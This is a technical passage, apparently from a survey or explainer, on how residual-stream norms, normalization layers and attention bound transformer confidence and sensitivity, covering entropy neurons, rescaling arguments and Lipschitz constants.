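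So the length of $h$ is constant to high precision in real models, and anyone with the last layer's weights can verify this from the output probabilities. But the ellipsoid barely restricts how confident the model can be, because it contains ties as well as outputs where one token dominates.

The constant also grows with the model's width $d$. Without an offset, the logit of token $i$ is $\sqrt d\,\vartheta_i$, where $\vartheta_i = (g\odot w_i)\cdot x/\|x\|$ depends only on the direction of $x$. If the top token's lead in $\vartheta$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, the logit gap grows like $\sqrt d$, and the softmax output approaches a *one-hot* distribution, in which one token has all the probability. With a lead of 0.1, the odds of the top token against the runner-up are about 10 to 1 at width 512, 600 to 1 at width 4,096 and 360,000 to 1 at width 16,384.

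This limit assumes that the values $\vartheta_i$ keep their size as the model gets wider. Random rows whose entries shrink like $1/\sqrt d$ violate the assumption, because their product with any given direction shrinks as well. But training can align rows with hidden states, so normalization does not prevent a wide model from becoming confident.

### The rescaling argument

Before the final normalization, the residual stream's length varies from input to input, but a simple construction shows that no fixed threshold on that length can imply anything about the output.

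Take a pre-norm transformer and a positive number $c$. Multiply by $c$ everything that writes to the residual stream, which means the token embeddings and the last matrix (with its offset, if any) of each attention and feed-forward part. Also multiply $\varepsilon$ by $c^2$. Then follow one input through the network:

1. The stream starts at $c\,x^{(0)}$ instead of $x^{(0)}$.
2. The first attention part reads a normalized copy of the stream. The factor $c$ cancels, so it reads the same vector as before and does the same computation.
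3. Its rescaled output matrix writes $c\,u_1$ instead of $u_1$, so the stream becomes $c\,(x^{(0)}+u_1)$.
4. The same thing happens at every later part, and the stream ends at $c\,x^{(L)}$.
5. The final normalization cancels $c$, and the logits come out as before.

If $\varepsilon$ keeps its old value, the two networks agree only approximately, but the difference is tiny unless the stream's norm is very small. In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the unembedding, dividing the final gains and offset by $c$ restores the logits.

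The two networks compute the same function, but every residual norm in one is $c$ times the corresponding norm in the other. This rescaling rules out any norm threshold that is supposed to hold for all pre-norm transformers, whether it is an upper or a lower limit and whichever layer it concerns. For example, if a model gives a token more than 99% probability when its last residual vector has length 5,000, setting $c = 0.01$ produces a model that gives the same probability at length 50. This refutes the claim that no pre-norm transformer can be that confident when its last residual vector is shorter than 100.

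A threshold that a developer has calibrated on one set of weights may still be useful for that model. For example, residual norms above 500 might accompany a certain kind of error in one checkpoint. But this would be a correlation, and the developer would have to check it again after further training, since the scale of the residual stream can drift without any change in what the model does.

The rescaling does not change ratios, such as the norm of one token's vector relative to another's, or the share of a vector's length that lies in a given subspace. It also does not change a bound that includes weights that compensate for $c$, such as $R \le D_W\|h\|$ in a network without a final normalization. Keeping that network's function the same requires dividing the unembedding rows by $c$, so $D_W$ shrinks as $\|h\|$ grows and their product stays the same.

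### Does training control the norm?

The loss in language-model training depends only on the output probabilities, so it gives almost no direct signal about the length of the last residual vector. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, prove this in one step. If multiplying the hidden state $H$ by any positive factor leaves the logits as they were, the loss $\mathcal L$ is constant along the ray through $H$, and its slope in that direction is zero:

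$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(H)\cdot H = 0.$$

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does distinguish between rescaled copies of a network. The prediction loss does not.

Sharma and Vu tested the consequences in *looped* language models, which run the same stack of blocks several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, and can make a prediction after each pass. They used models with 44 million and 129 million parameters that made four passes, and removed the normalization that some looped models place between passes. With an RMSNorm before the unembedding, the part of the gradient along $H$ was about $10^{-8}$ of the total. Without that RMSNorm, it was between 5% and 7%.

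The table gives results for the larger model, trained with a loss after every pass. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training set-up | Norm after four passes | Perplexity after one pass | Perplexity after four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before the unembedding | 56,051 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| No normalization before the unembedding | 77 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
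| RMSNorm plus a penalty on the norm | 22 | 4.67 | 4.53 |

Predictions were broadly similar even when norms differed by a factor of more than 2,000. In a more direct test, Sharma and Vu rescaled each token's vector after every pass to the length it had after the first. In the RMSNorm models, the final norms fell to between 40% and 55% of their usual values, but the loss rose by only 0.0004 to 0.0005. They also multiplied the final hidden state of Ouro, a published looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the loss barely changed.

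The large norm did harm the model indirectly. Each pass adds an update that depends only on the stream's direction, so the longer the stream already is, the less the update turns it. In the model with norms in the tens of thousands, the last three passes brought almost no improvement, while the other two models improved with each added pass. This effect depends on the ratio of the update's length to the stream's length, which doesn't change when both are rescaled by the same factor.

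These models are small and pass the same vector repeatedly through a loop, so ordinary transformers may not show the same drift. The zero-slope result does apply to ordinary transformers, because it requires only a normalization between the last residual vector and the logits.

### A proposed bound on all reachable logits

Ganapavarapu (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to use activation norms to enclose every logit vector that a model can produce on any prompt. The proof goes as follows:

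1. Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream, whose length has a limit. The block's update therefore has a length of at most some finite number $\kappa_\ell$.
2. The final residual vector is the sum of the embedding and all the updates, so it lies in the sum of the regions that contain them.
3. The logits are a linear function of this vector, so they lie in the image of that sum under the unembedding matrix, shifted by any offset.

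The bound on the residual stream is sound. The post derives it from the Lipschitz constants of matrices and activation functions, but this argument does not quite cover attention. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors of bounded length, though, so its output is also bounded.

The error is in the last step, which applies the unembedding matrix to the raw residual vector and leaves out the final normalization. Qasim and colleagues use the same shorthand, but it doesn't affect their result because they need only the fact that the residual stream determines the output. The omission invalidates a theorem about the size of the logits, because multiplying everything written to the stream by a small $c$ shrinks the proposed region by the factor $c$ but does not change the logits. With gains of one and an unembedding matrix of full rank, the logits fall outside the region once its radius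 in hidden-state space is below $\sqrt d$.

In trained models, the region is more likely to be far too large. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the residual norm of the first token in GPT-2 Medium reaches about 3,600, so the limit on the stream has to be at least that high. The model's width is 1,024, so its normalized vector has length 32 with gains of one, and the region is over 100 times too wide in every direction.

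The theorem describes the region as a sum of ellipsoids, an *ellipsotope*, but the shape is simpler than that suggests. The proof defines each ellipsoid as a ball around the origin, so their sum is a larger ball whose radius is the sum of theirs. The unembedding matrix maps this ball to a single ellipsoid. A more informative shape would have to account for the directions in which each block's output matrix can write.

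With the final normalization included, the logits lie on the ellipsoid of Finlayson and colleagues whatever the blocks do, so the problem has a simpler and exact answer. Ganapavarapu's suggestion of using the bounds to limit how much each layer can move the logits also fails, because a layer can lengthen the residual stream, and the final normalization then shrinks the contributions of all the other layers. Baroni and colleagues estimated the effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the correct token's logit while holding the normalization factor fixed. On average, their estimates were off by 49% of the size of the true effect.

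### How length returns as a temperature

A layer can change the length of the stream with almost no direct effect on the logits, because the unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions. These directions make up its *effective null space*. Split the final residual vector into two perpendicular parts, $x = a + b$, where $b$ lies in the effective null space. (For LayerNorm, let $x$ be the vector after subtraction of the mean.) Write $\tilde w_i = g\odot w_i$ for the unembedding rows with the gains included, and take the null space of the matrix with these rows. Up to $\varepsilon$ and any offset, the logits are

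$$z_i = \sqrt d\,\frac{\tilde w_i\cdot a + \tilde w_i\cdot b}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt d\,\|a\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}}\;\tilde w_i\cdot\frac{a}{\|a\|}.$$

The direction of $a$ determines the ranking of the tokens, while $b$ appears only in the denominator. Compared with the case $b = 0$, every logit is smaller by the factor

$$T = \sqrt{1+\frac{\|b\|^2}{\|a\|^2}},$$

so $b$ acts exactly like a temperature. If $a$ and $b$ are equally long, the temperature is 1.41.

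Lengthening $a$ while $b$ stays the same therefore sharpens the distribution, and lengthening $b$ instead flattens it. Both changes raise the norm of the whole vector, so a rise in the norm does not show whether confidence has increased or decreased.

The split does give a bound for individual inputs. Let $\beta = \|b\|/\|x\|$ be the length of the null-space part relative to the whole, $D$ the largest distance between the rows $\tilde w_i$, and $\sigma$ the largest factor by which the unembedding matrix (with gains) can stretch a vector in the null space. The part $a$ has relative length $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$. The part $b$ adds a vector of length at most $\sqrt d\,\sigma\beta$ to the logits, and two entries of a vector differ by at most $\sqrt2$ times its length. Together,

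$$R \le \sqrt d\,\Big(D\sqrt{1-\beta^2} + \sqrt2\,\sigma\beta\Big).$$

The table shows the result for a width of 4,096, $D = 1$, a negligible $\sigma$ and 128,256 tokens.

| Relative length $\beta$ | Temperature $T$ | Largest range | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 64.0 | $2\times10^{-23}$ below 1 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 55.4 | $10^{-19}$ below 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.29 | 27.9 | $10^{-7}$ below 1 |
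| 0.95 | 3.20 | 20.0 | 0.9997 |
| 0.97 | 4.11 | 15.6 | 0.978 |
| 0.98 | 5.03 | 12.7 | 0.726 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 9.0 | 0.061 |

Excluding 99% confidence requires a range below 16.36, so $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ must be below $16.36/64 = 0.256$ and $\beta$ above 0.967. The null-space part must therefore have at least about 97% of the vector's length, making it at least 3.8 times as long as the part that determines the ranking. The leakage through $\sigma$ must also be small. At this $\beta$, it adds less than 1 to the range only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.011.

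An operator could check this guarantee on each input, and rescaling doesn't affect it because $\beta$ is a ratio. It works in only one direction, since a small $\beta$ doesn't ensure high confidence. A developer also can't compare $\beta$ between models without comparing $D$, because longer unembedding rows can cancel the effect of a large null-space part.

### Entropy neurons

Researchers have found components in language models that work through this mechanism. A *neuron* in a feed-forward network adds a multiple of one fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium replica. Its output weight vector was among the longest in the model, but its effect was the most uniform across the logits of all the neurons studied. Adding the same amount to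 every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so the neuron seemed to have almost no purpose.

When they fixed the neuron's activation at larger values, the final LayerNorm's divisor rose sharply and the entropy of the output increased, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called this neuron an *entropy neuron*. Another neuron, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.89), lowered the entropy.

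Gurnee and colleagues warn that these interventions don't prove that the model uses the neurons to express uncertainty. They also found cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. The formula for $T$ allows for this because, if $b$ already points the other way, adding to it makes it shorter at first, and the temperature falls.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 Small has hidden states of 768 numbers, and the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop to nearly zero around the 755th, which leaves an effective null space of about a dozen dimensions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space. To test whether these neurons act through the LayerNorm, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss, once normally and once with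 the LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. The two changes were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the divisor fixed.

They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest being the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. When text repeats itself, a model can easily become very confident that the repetition will continue. The neurons raised the entropy in such text, which limits the loss when the repetition stops.

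In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found the same mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, which uses RMSNorm. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into a large set of learned directions. Two opposite directions, closely aligned with the effective null space, together tracked the entropy of the output. Removing the information along them lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held the RMSNorm divisor fixed. Removing other directions in the null space had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of those directions serve other purposes, such as marking tokens that attract a lot of attention.

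Entropy neurons do not account for every difference in confidence. Developers usually train a base model further so that it follows instructions, and this often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models' entropy neurons before and after this training and finds largely the same neurons with very similar weights. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the paper compares weights, and a neuron can activate more or less strongly even if its output weights stay the same.

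### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work only by changing the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this by removing the LayerNorms from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation of each token's vector with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adjust. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. Their loss per token was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the best comparison model's on a filtered text collection.

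In GPT-2 Medium, they then replaced the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the model without LayerNorm. The algebra predicts this result because, with a constant divisor, $b$ reaches only the unembedding matrix, where it has no effect.

The model without LayerNorm was also more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original, but with an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for that alone and suggest that the other parts of the network also work less well with vectors of varying length. The extra training may also have contributed, because these figures compare the new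 model with the original GPT-2 rather than with a copy that had the same training.

Removing the final LayerNorm makes the raw norm meaningful again. With a constant divisor $\bar\sigma$, the logit range obeys

$$R \le \frac{D\,\|x-\mu\|}{\bar\sigma},$$

so a short residual vector once more rules out a confident output. But the range no longer has a maximum that holds for all inputs. With a final normalization, the loss on a single token can never exceed $R + \log V$, which is 76 nats in the example with a range of 64. Without one, a long enough vector can make the loss as large as it likes. On the unfiltered text collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130 compared with 2.44, which Baroni and colleagues put down to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of sequences.

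## How do activation norms limit the sensitivity of a single layer?

The final normalization removes the length of the residual vector, but a change of a given size still moves the normalized vector much further when the original vector is short. Attention's worst-case sensitivity instead rises with the length of its inputs. The remaining parts of a layer are simpler, and some have the same Lipschitz constant at every input.

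### Softmax and linear maps

When the logits change by a small vector $v$, the softmax probabilities change by $Jv$, where $J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The product $v^\top J v$ is the variance of the entries of $v$ under the distribution $p$. Any two entries of $v$ differ by at most $\sqrt2\,\|v\|$, and the variance of numbers in an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared length, so $v^\top J v$ is at most $\|v\|^2/2$. The largest eigenvalue of $J$ is therefore at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. Luo and colleagues confirm that 1/2 is the exact Lipschitz constant of softmax, where earlier work gave 1.

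The slope of softmax at a particular output can be far smaller than its maximum. It never exceeds twice the largest value of $p_i(1-p_i)$, so it is at most 0.02 when one token has 99% of the probability. When all 128,256 tokens of the Llama-style model are equally likely, it is about 0.000008. Softmax reacts most strongly when a few tokens split most of the probability about evenly.

For a linear map, the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is the largest singular value of the map's matrix, and in the maximum norm it is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with independent random entries of size 0.02 has a constant of about 2.6 in the Euclidean norm and about 68 in the maximum norm.

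The nonlinear functions between the matrices of a feed-forward part add little to its sensitivity. Two common choices, ReLU and GELU, have Lipschitz constants of 1 and about 1.13. However, Llama models and many others use a *gated* feed-forward part, which multiplies two functions of the same input entry by entry. Like $x^2$, this product gets steeper as its input grows, so its constant on inputs of norm up to $R$ grows in proportion to $R$. A gated part has a finite constant only because normalization limits the norm of its input.

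### The derivative of RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides $x$ by $r = \sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon}$ and multiplies by the gains $g$. A change in $x$ affects both the vector and the divisor, and differentiating both gives

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(g)}{r}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, use this formula to limit the sensitivity of a network that judges generated images. The matrix in brackets leaves a change perpendicular to $x$ as it is, because such a change hardly alters the length of $x$. It multiplies a change along $x$ by $\varepsilon/r^2$, which is almost zero for any vector of ordinary length. The slope of the layer is therefore at most

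$$\frac{\max_i|g_i|}{r} \;\approx\; \frac{\sqrt d\,\max_i|g_i|}{\|x\|}.$$

Doubling the length of $x$ halves this limit. As $x$ approaches zero, the limit rises to $\max_i|g_i|/\sqrt\varepsilon$, an upper bound that holds for all inputs. The table gives the slope for a width of 4,096 and gains of one.

| Norm of $x$ | Slope with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | Slope with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
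| 0 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 305 |
| 1 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Besides preventing division by zero, $\varepsilon$ gives RMSNorm a finite Lipschitz constant. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers that constant, but vectors shorter than about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ then come out well below the usual length. At a width of $d = 4{,}096$, that threshold is 0.2 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Lowering the constant to 1 requires $\varepsilon = 1$, which raises the threshold to 64.

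The same limit applies to LayerNorm with $\|x-\mu\|$ in place of $\|x\|$, because subtracting the mean never lengthens a change in $x$. A vector whose entries are all close to 1,000 is very long, but LayerNorm can still be extremely sensitive there because subtracting the mean leaves a short vector.

### Minimum norms on real inputs

The ceiling of 316 describes vectors near zero, which a trained model may never produce. If every vector that reaches a normalization layer has norm at least $r_0$, a much lower limit applies. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, prove it for any two such vectors, not only for small changes. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$, then

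$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|\,\|y\|\left(\frac{\|x\|}{\|y\|}+\frac{\|y\|}{\|x\|}-2\cos\theta\right) \ge \|x\|\,\|y\|\,(2-2\cos\theta),$$

because a positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2. The last bracket is the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. That distance is therefore at most $\|x-y\|/r_0$.

Kashyap and colleagues need this result to limit how far an error in one layer can spread when their method removes parts of a trained model. They measured the norms of the activations entering the normalization layers of several models, using 100 samples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. The smallest norm in a layer ranged from 0.2 to 60 and tended to be larger in deeper layers.

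They conclude that $1/r_0$ is at most 5. But their formula scales vectors to length 1, whereas RMSNorm scales them to $\sqrt d$, which makes the slope $\sqrt d$ times as large. At a width of 4,096 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a minimum norm of 0.2 allows a slope of up to 225, not much better than the ceiling of 316 that $\varepsilon$ alone guarantees. A minimum of 60 lowers the limit to 1.07, so how much the measurement helps depends heavily on the layer.

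Kashyap and colleagues overstate the result when they present it as evidence that well-trained transformers are Lipschitz, contrary to earlier claims. They acknowledge that the minimum isn't guaranteed to hold for all inputs, and a prompt outside the 100 samples, especially one an attacker designed, could produce a shorter vector. Their argument covers the normalization layers but leaves attention for future work.

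An operator doesn't need a minimum over a dataset to bound the reaction to one input. If the current vector has norm $N$ and a change has length $\delta < N$, the changed vector has norm at least $N-\delta$. With gains of one and $\varepsilon$ left out, the normalized vector then moves by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\delta}{\sqrt{N(N-\delta)}}.$$

For $N = 100$, $\delta = 1$ and a width of 4,096, the bound is 0.64, or 1% of the normalized length. The guarantee covers every change of length up to $\delta$ at that layer, and the operator only has to measure $N$.

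### Why relative changes are the fair measure

Low sensitivity to a change of fixed size doesn't make a model robust. If everything a pre-norm transformer writes to the residual stream is multiplied by 100, the slope of each normalization layer is divided by 100, but the model still computes the same function. Replacing one word in the prompt now changes the stream by 100 times as much, so the normalized vectors move as far as before.

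Dividing the size of the change by the length of the vector removes this ambiguity. For gains of one and a negligible $\varepsilon$, a 1% change in the stream moves the normalized vector by at most 1% of its length, whatever the stream's norm. Most changes that arise inside a network scale with the stream. Rounding errors do too, because floating-point numbers have a fixed relative precision. A limit on absolute changes is still meaningful within one set of weights, for instance if a researcher adds a vector of known length to the stream. But a model is not safer than another just because its residual vectors are longer.

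### Why attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily long. The idea is already visible when each token's vector is a single number. Let token $i$ give token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$, for a fixed number $a$, and let the output be the weighted average of all the $x_j$. At $x_i = 0$, all $n$ weights are equal, whatever the other tokens are, and the derivative of output $i$ with respect to $x_i$ is

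$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \frac1n.$$

The variance can be as large as one likes, so the slope has no limit.

Suppose three tokens have values 0, 100 and −100, and $a = 1$. The output for the first token is 0, the average of the three values. If the first token's value rises to 0.01, the second token's score rises to 1 and the third's falls to −1. The output rises to about 57, a change more than 5,000 times as large as the change in the input. The slope at zero is 6,667, compared with 67 when the other two values are 10 and −10, so it grows with the square of the spread.

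Kim and colleagues show that adding offsets to the queries and keys doesn't solve the problem. They suggest that it could make training unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that a model can receive only finitely many different inputs, so the norms of those inputs are bounded. This ensures a finite constant for real inputs, but a useful guarantee also requires knowing its value.

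### Attention on inputs of limited length

Castin and colleagues calculated how large the constant can be when all $n$ token vectors have norm at most $R$. (In this section $R$ is a radius, not the logit range.) They measure a change by stacking all the token vectors into one long vector and taking its Euclidean length. Write $A = K^\top Q/\sqrt k$ for the matrix that produces the attention scores, and $\|A\|$ and $\|V\|$ for largest singular values. For one attention head $f$ without a mask, in which every token can attend to every other, their theorem is

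$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

With the mask that text-generating models use, the bound has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$, although the proof in the paper's appendix gives $n+1$ both with and without the mask. For fixed weights and radius, the bound grows like $C\sqrt n$.

The square root comes from tokens that many others attend to. If all $n$ tokens give most of their attention to the same token, moving that token by a distance $\delta$ moves every output by about $\delta$. Together, the $n$ changes have length about $\sqrt n\,\delta$.

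No attention score can be larger in size than $\|A\|R^2$. Castin and colleagues estimated a related quantity, $\gamma R^2$, where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$ and is at most $\|A\|$. Their estimates of $\gamma R^2$ were between about 100 and 1,000 in the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2. With $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, $\|V\| = 1$ and 1,000 tokens, the bound on the layer's sensitivity is about 11,000 without a mask and 5,500 with one.

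Castin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the worst case. If $V$ is the identity and $n \le 1 + e^{2\gamma R^2}$, which holds for any realistic text, some input has a local constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. This is about 16 for 1,000 tokens. The theorems therefore establish the growth rate, but the worst case for 1,000 tokens could lie anywhere between 16 and 11,000. When all $n$ vectors are identical, however, the local constant is 1 regardless of $n$.

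An intermediate step of the proof implies a different bound for any single output vector, $\|V\|(1+2\|A\|R^2)$, which doesn't depend on $n$. In the example it equals 201. This bound is relevant in the last block, where the prediction of the next token depends on only one token's output. In earlier blocks, all the outputs feed into later attention, so the bound for the whole sequence is relevant instead.

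### Very long vectors and very long texts

A second theorem concerns very long vectors. Fix the directions and relative lengths of the tokens, and multiply all of them by a growing factor $R$. If each token has a unique best match, the one token to which it assigns the highest score, then

$$\text{local constant} \le \theta(R)\,\|V\|\sqrt n,$$

where $\theta(R)$ approaches 1 exponentially fast. The factor $R^2$ has disappeared. As the scores move apart, each token gives almost all its attention to its best match. Softmax then barely reacts to small changes, and the head simply copies the vector it has selected.

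The theorem covers all inputs except a set of measure zero, so a randomly drawn input is almost never an exception. That isn't enough for a safety guarantee, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Castin and colleagues give exceptions where the slope grows like $R^2$. Inputs near the exceptions are also a problem at any finite radius. If the best match leads by only 0.01 at $R = 1$, it leads by 1 at $R = 10$, and the runner-up still gets a considerable share of the attention. Castin and colleagues call the large-$R$ regime oversimplified, since real attention usually spreads over several tokens.

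For extremely long texts, the $\sqrt n$ bound becomes too loose. A third theorem, based on calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, removes the dependence on $n$:

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

This bound treats the text as a distribution of points and measures how far the points must move to turn one distribution into another. It also holds for any finite number of tokens. But with $\|A\|R^2 = 100$ and $\|V\| = 1$, the bound is about $2\times10^{89}$, so the $\sqrt n$ bound is tighter for any text that anyone could process.

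Exponential growth does occur, though. When $n$ is close to $e^{2\gamma R^2}$ and $V$ is the identity, Castin and colleagues construct inputs with a constant of about $\tfrac12\gamma R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$. In these inputs, one token differs from a huge number of identical ones. This case requires too many tokens to matter in practice, but it rules out a much better bound that holds for all sequence lengths.

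### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on ordinary text, using passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. They used ten passages for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. Because the derivative for 100 tokens is a matrix with 76,800 rows and columns, they found its largest singular value by repeated multiplication, without writing out the matrix.

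In BERT and in a randomly initialised GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the constant, while the worst-case rate of $\sqrt n$ would quadruple it. In pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues trace this to the model's learned position vectors, which make the magnitude of the normalized tokens vary with the length of the text. The theorem still holds, but it assumes a fixed radius $R$, and here the radius changed with $n$.

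They then tested the worst case with inputs that put one token on one side of the origin and all the others at a single point elsewhere on the same line. On these inputs the constant grew like $\sqrt n$. For BERT, the vectors were about as long as those from real text, with radii of 15.5 and 21.5. For the randomly initialised GPT-2, they had to use a radius of 100 because smaller radii gave slower growth. Real inputs to GPT-2 have a radius of 27.7, the square root of its width (768).

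These inputs confirm that the bound has the right growth rate for the attention layer in isolation. But the researchers fed these vectors directly into the layer, and no experiment showed that a prompt could produce them. The measurements on text also stop at 100 tokens, so the $n^{1/4}$ rate may not hold for prompts of many thousands of tokens.

### What normalization contributes to the attention bound

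Attention in a pre-norm transformer takes normalized vectors as input, so the weights determine the radius $R$. For RMSNorm, $R$ is at most $\sqrt d\,\max_i|g_i|$. LayerNorm adds the length of the offset $b$ to this bound.

But a bound with this radius covers only changes to the normalized vectors. A change to the residual stream passes through the normalization layer first, and the slope of that layer multiplies the bound. For RMSNorm followed by attention, the local constant is at most

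$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\cdot\frac{\sqrt d\,\max_i|g_i|}{\min_i\|x_i\|},$$

where the minimum runs over the tokens in the text. A single short vector is enough to raise the bound for the whole sequence. In the masked example with a bound of 5,500, gains of one and a width of 4,096, the combined figure is 35,000 if the shortest residual vector has norm 10, and 550 if it has norm 640. The residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, adds at most 1.

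Castin and colleagues suggest absorbing the gains into the attention weights, so that normalization only projects each vector onto a sphere of radius 1, and then applying their theorem with $R = 1$. Rewriting the weights this way is valid, but the theorem then bounds only the attention step. To cover normalization as well, the bound must be multiplied by the projection's slope, $1/\|x\|$.

Real layers also have many heads. Kim and colleagues bound the whole layer's constant by summing the heads' constants, each multiplied by the largest singular value of the matrix that writes that head's output to the stream. The sum is only an upper limit, since the same change may not affect every head.

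### Bounds that use the attention pattern

The bounds so far allow for the worst possible attention weights. Luo and colleagues describe a later result by Yudin and colleagues (2025) that uses the weights of the actual input. If $X$ is the matrix of all token vectors, $P$ the matrix of attention weights and $P_i$ the weights of token $i$, the local constant of one head is at most

$$\|V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(P_i)-P_iP_i^\top\big\|\right).$$

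The last factor is the slope of softmax, which is 1/2 at a two-way tie and almost zero when one token gets all the attention. The table shows the bound for the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, $\|V\| = 1$ and $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, with $\|X\|^2$ at its largest possible value, $nR^2$. Castin and colleagues' bound is 11,000 in every case.

| Attention weights of each token | Largest slope of softmax | Local bound |
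|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 201 |
| 50% on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 99% on one token | 0.02 | 4,000 |
| 99.99% on one token | 0.0002 | 72 |

The local bound is much tighter when attention is very even or very concentrated, and much looser near a tie. Since both bounds hold, an operator can compute both and use the smaller one.

Unlike the radius-based bound, the local bound guarantees the slope only at a single input. The attention weights change as the input changes, and the slope can rise quickly near a point where two tokens compete for attention. A proof that covers all input changes up to a given size therefore has to bound the attention weights throughout that neighbourhood.

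### Layers that are Lipschitz by design

Designers can also replace the parts that cause the trouble. Kim and colleagues propose *L2 attention*, which scores two tokens by the distance between them instead of their dot product:

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|Qx_i-Qx_j\|^2}{\sqrt k}\right).$$

In ordinary attention, a token at zero gives every other token the same weight, regardless of distance. In L2 attention, the weight falls so fast with distance that distant tokens contribute almost nothing to the variance. For three tokens at 0, $t$ and $-t$, with weights proportional to $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, the variance under the first token's attention weights never exceeds 0.47 for any $t$.

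The proof requires queries and keys to use the same matrix $Q$, because L2 attention with two arbitrary matrices is not Lipschitz. It also needs one extra multiplication by a matrix made from $Q$. With $Q_h$ and $V_h$ for the matrices of head $h$ and $O$ for the output matrix, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{\frac nk}\,\big(4\phi^{-1}(n-1)+1\big)\,\|O\|\sqrt{\sum_h\|Q_h\|^2\|V_h\|^2}, \qquad \phi(t) = t\,e^{t+1}.$$

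The bound doesn't depend on a radius, so it holds for inputs of any norm. It still grows with the number of tokens $n$, slightly more slowly than $\sqrt n\log n$. For 1,000 tokens and 128 numbers per head, the factor multiplying the weight norms is about 52.

Dividing an attention layer by its bound would reduce its Lipschitz constant to at most 1. Castin and colleagues warn that dividing by the bound for text of any length would severely weaken the layer on short texts. They consider the method more promising for image models, where the number of tokens is fixed and the $\sqrt n$ bound applies.

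Another option is *cosine attention*, which scales every query and key to length 1 before comparing them and multiplies the result by a factor with a fixed maximum. Li and colleagues used it in their image-judging network, along with limits on the weight matrices and small initial factors on each layer's output. An ordinary transformer in that role collapsed during training, but the restricted version trained well and led to better images than a convolutional network did. They tested all three changes together, so it's unclear how much cosine attention contributed.

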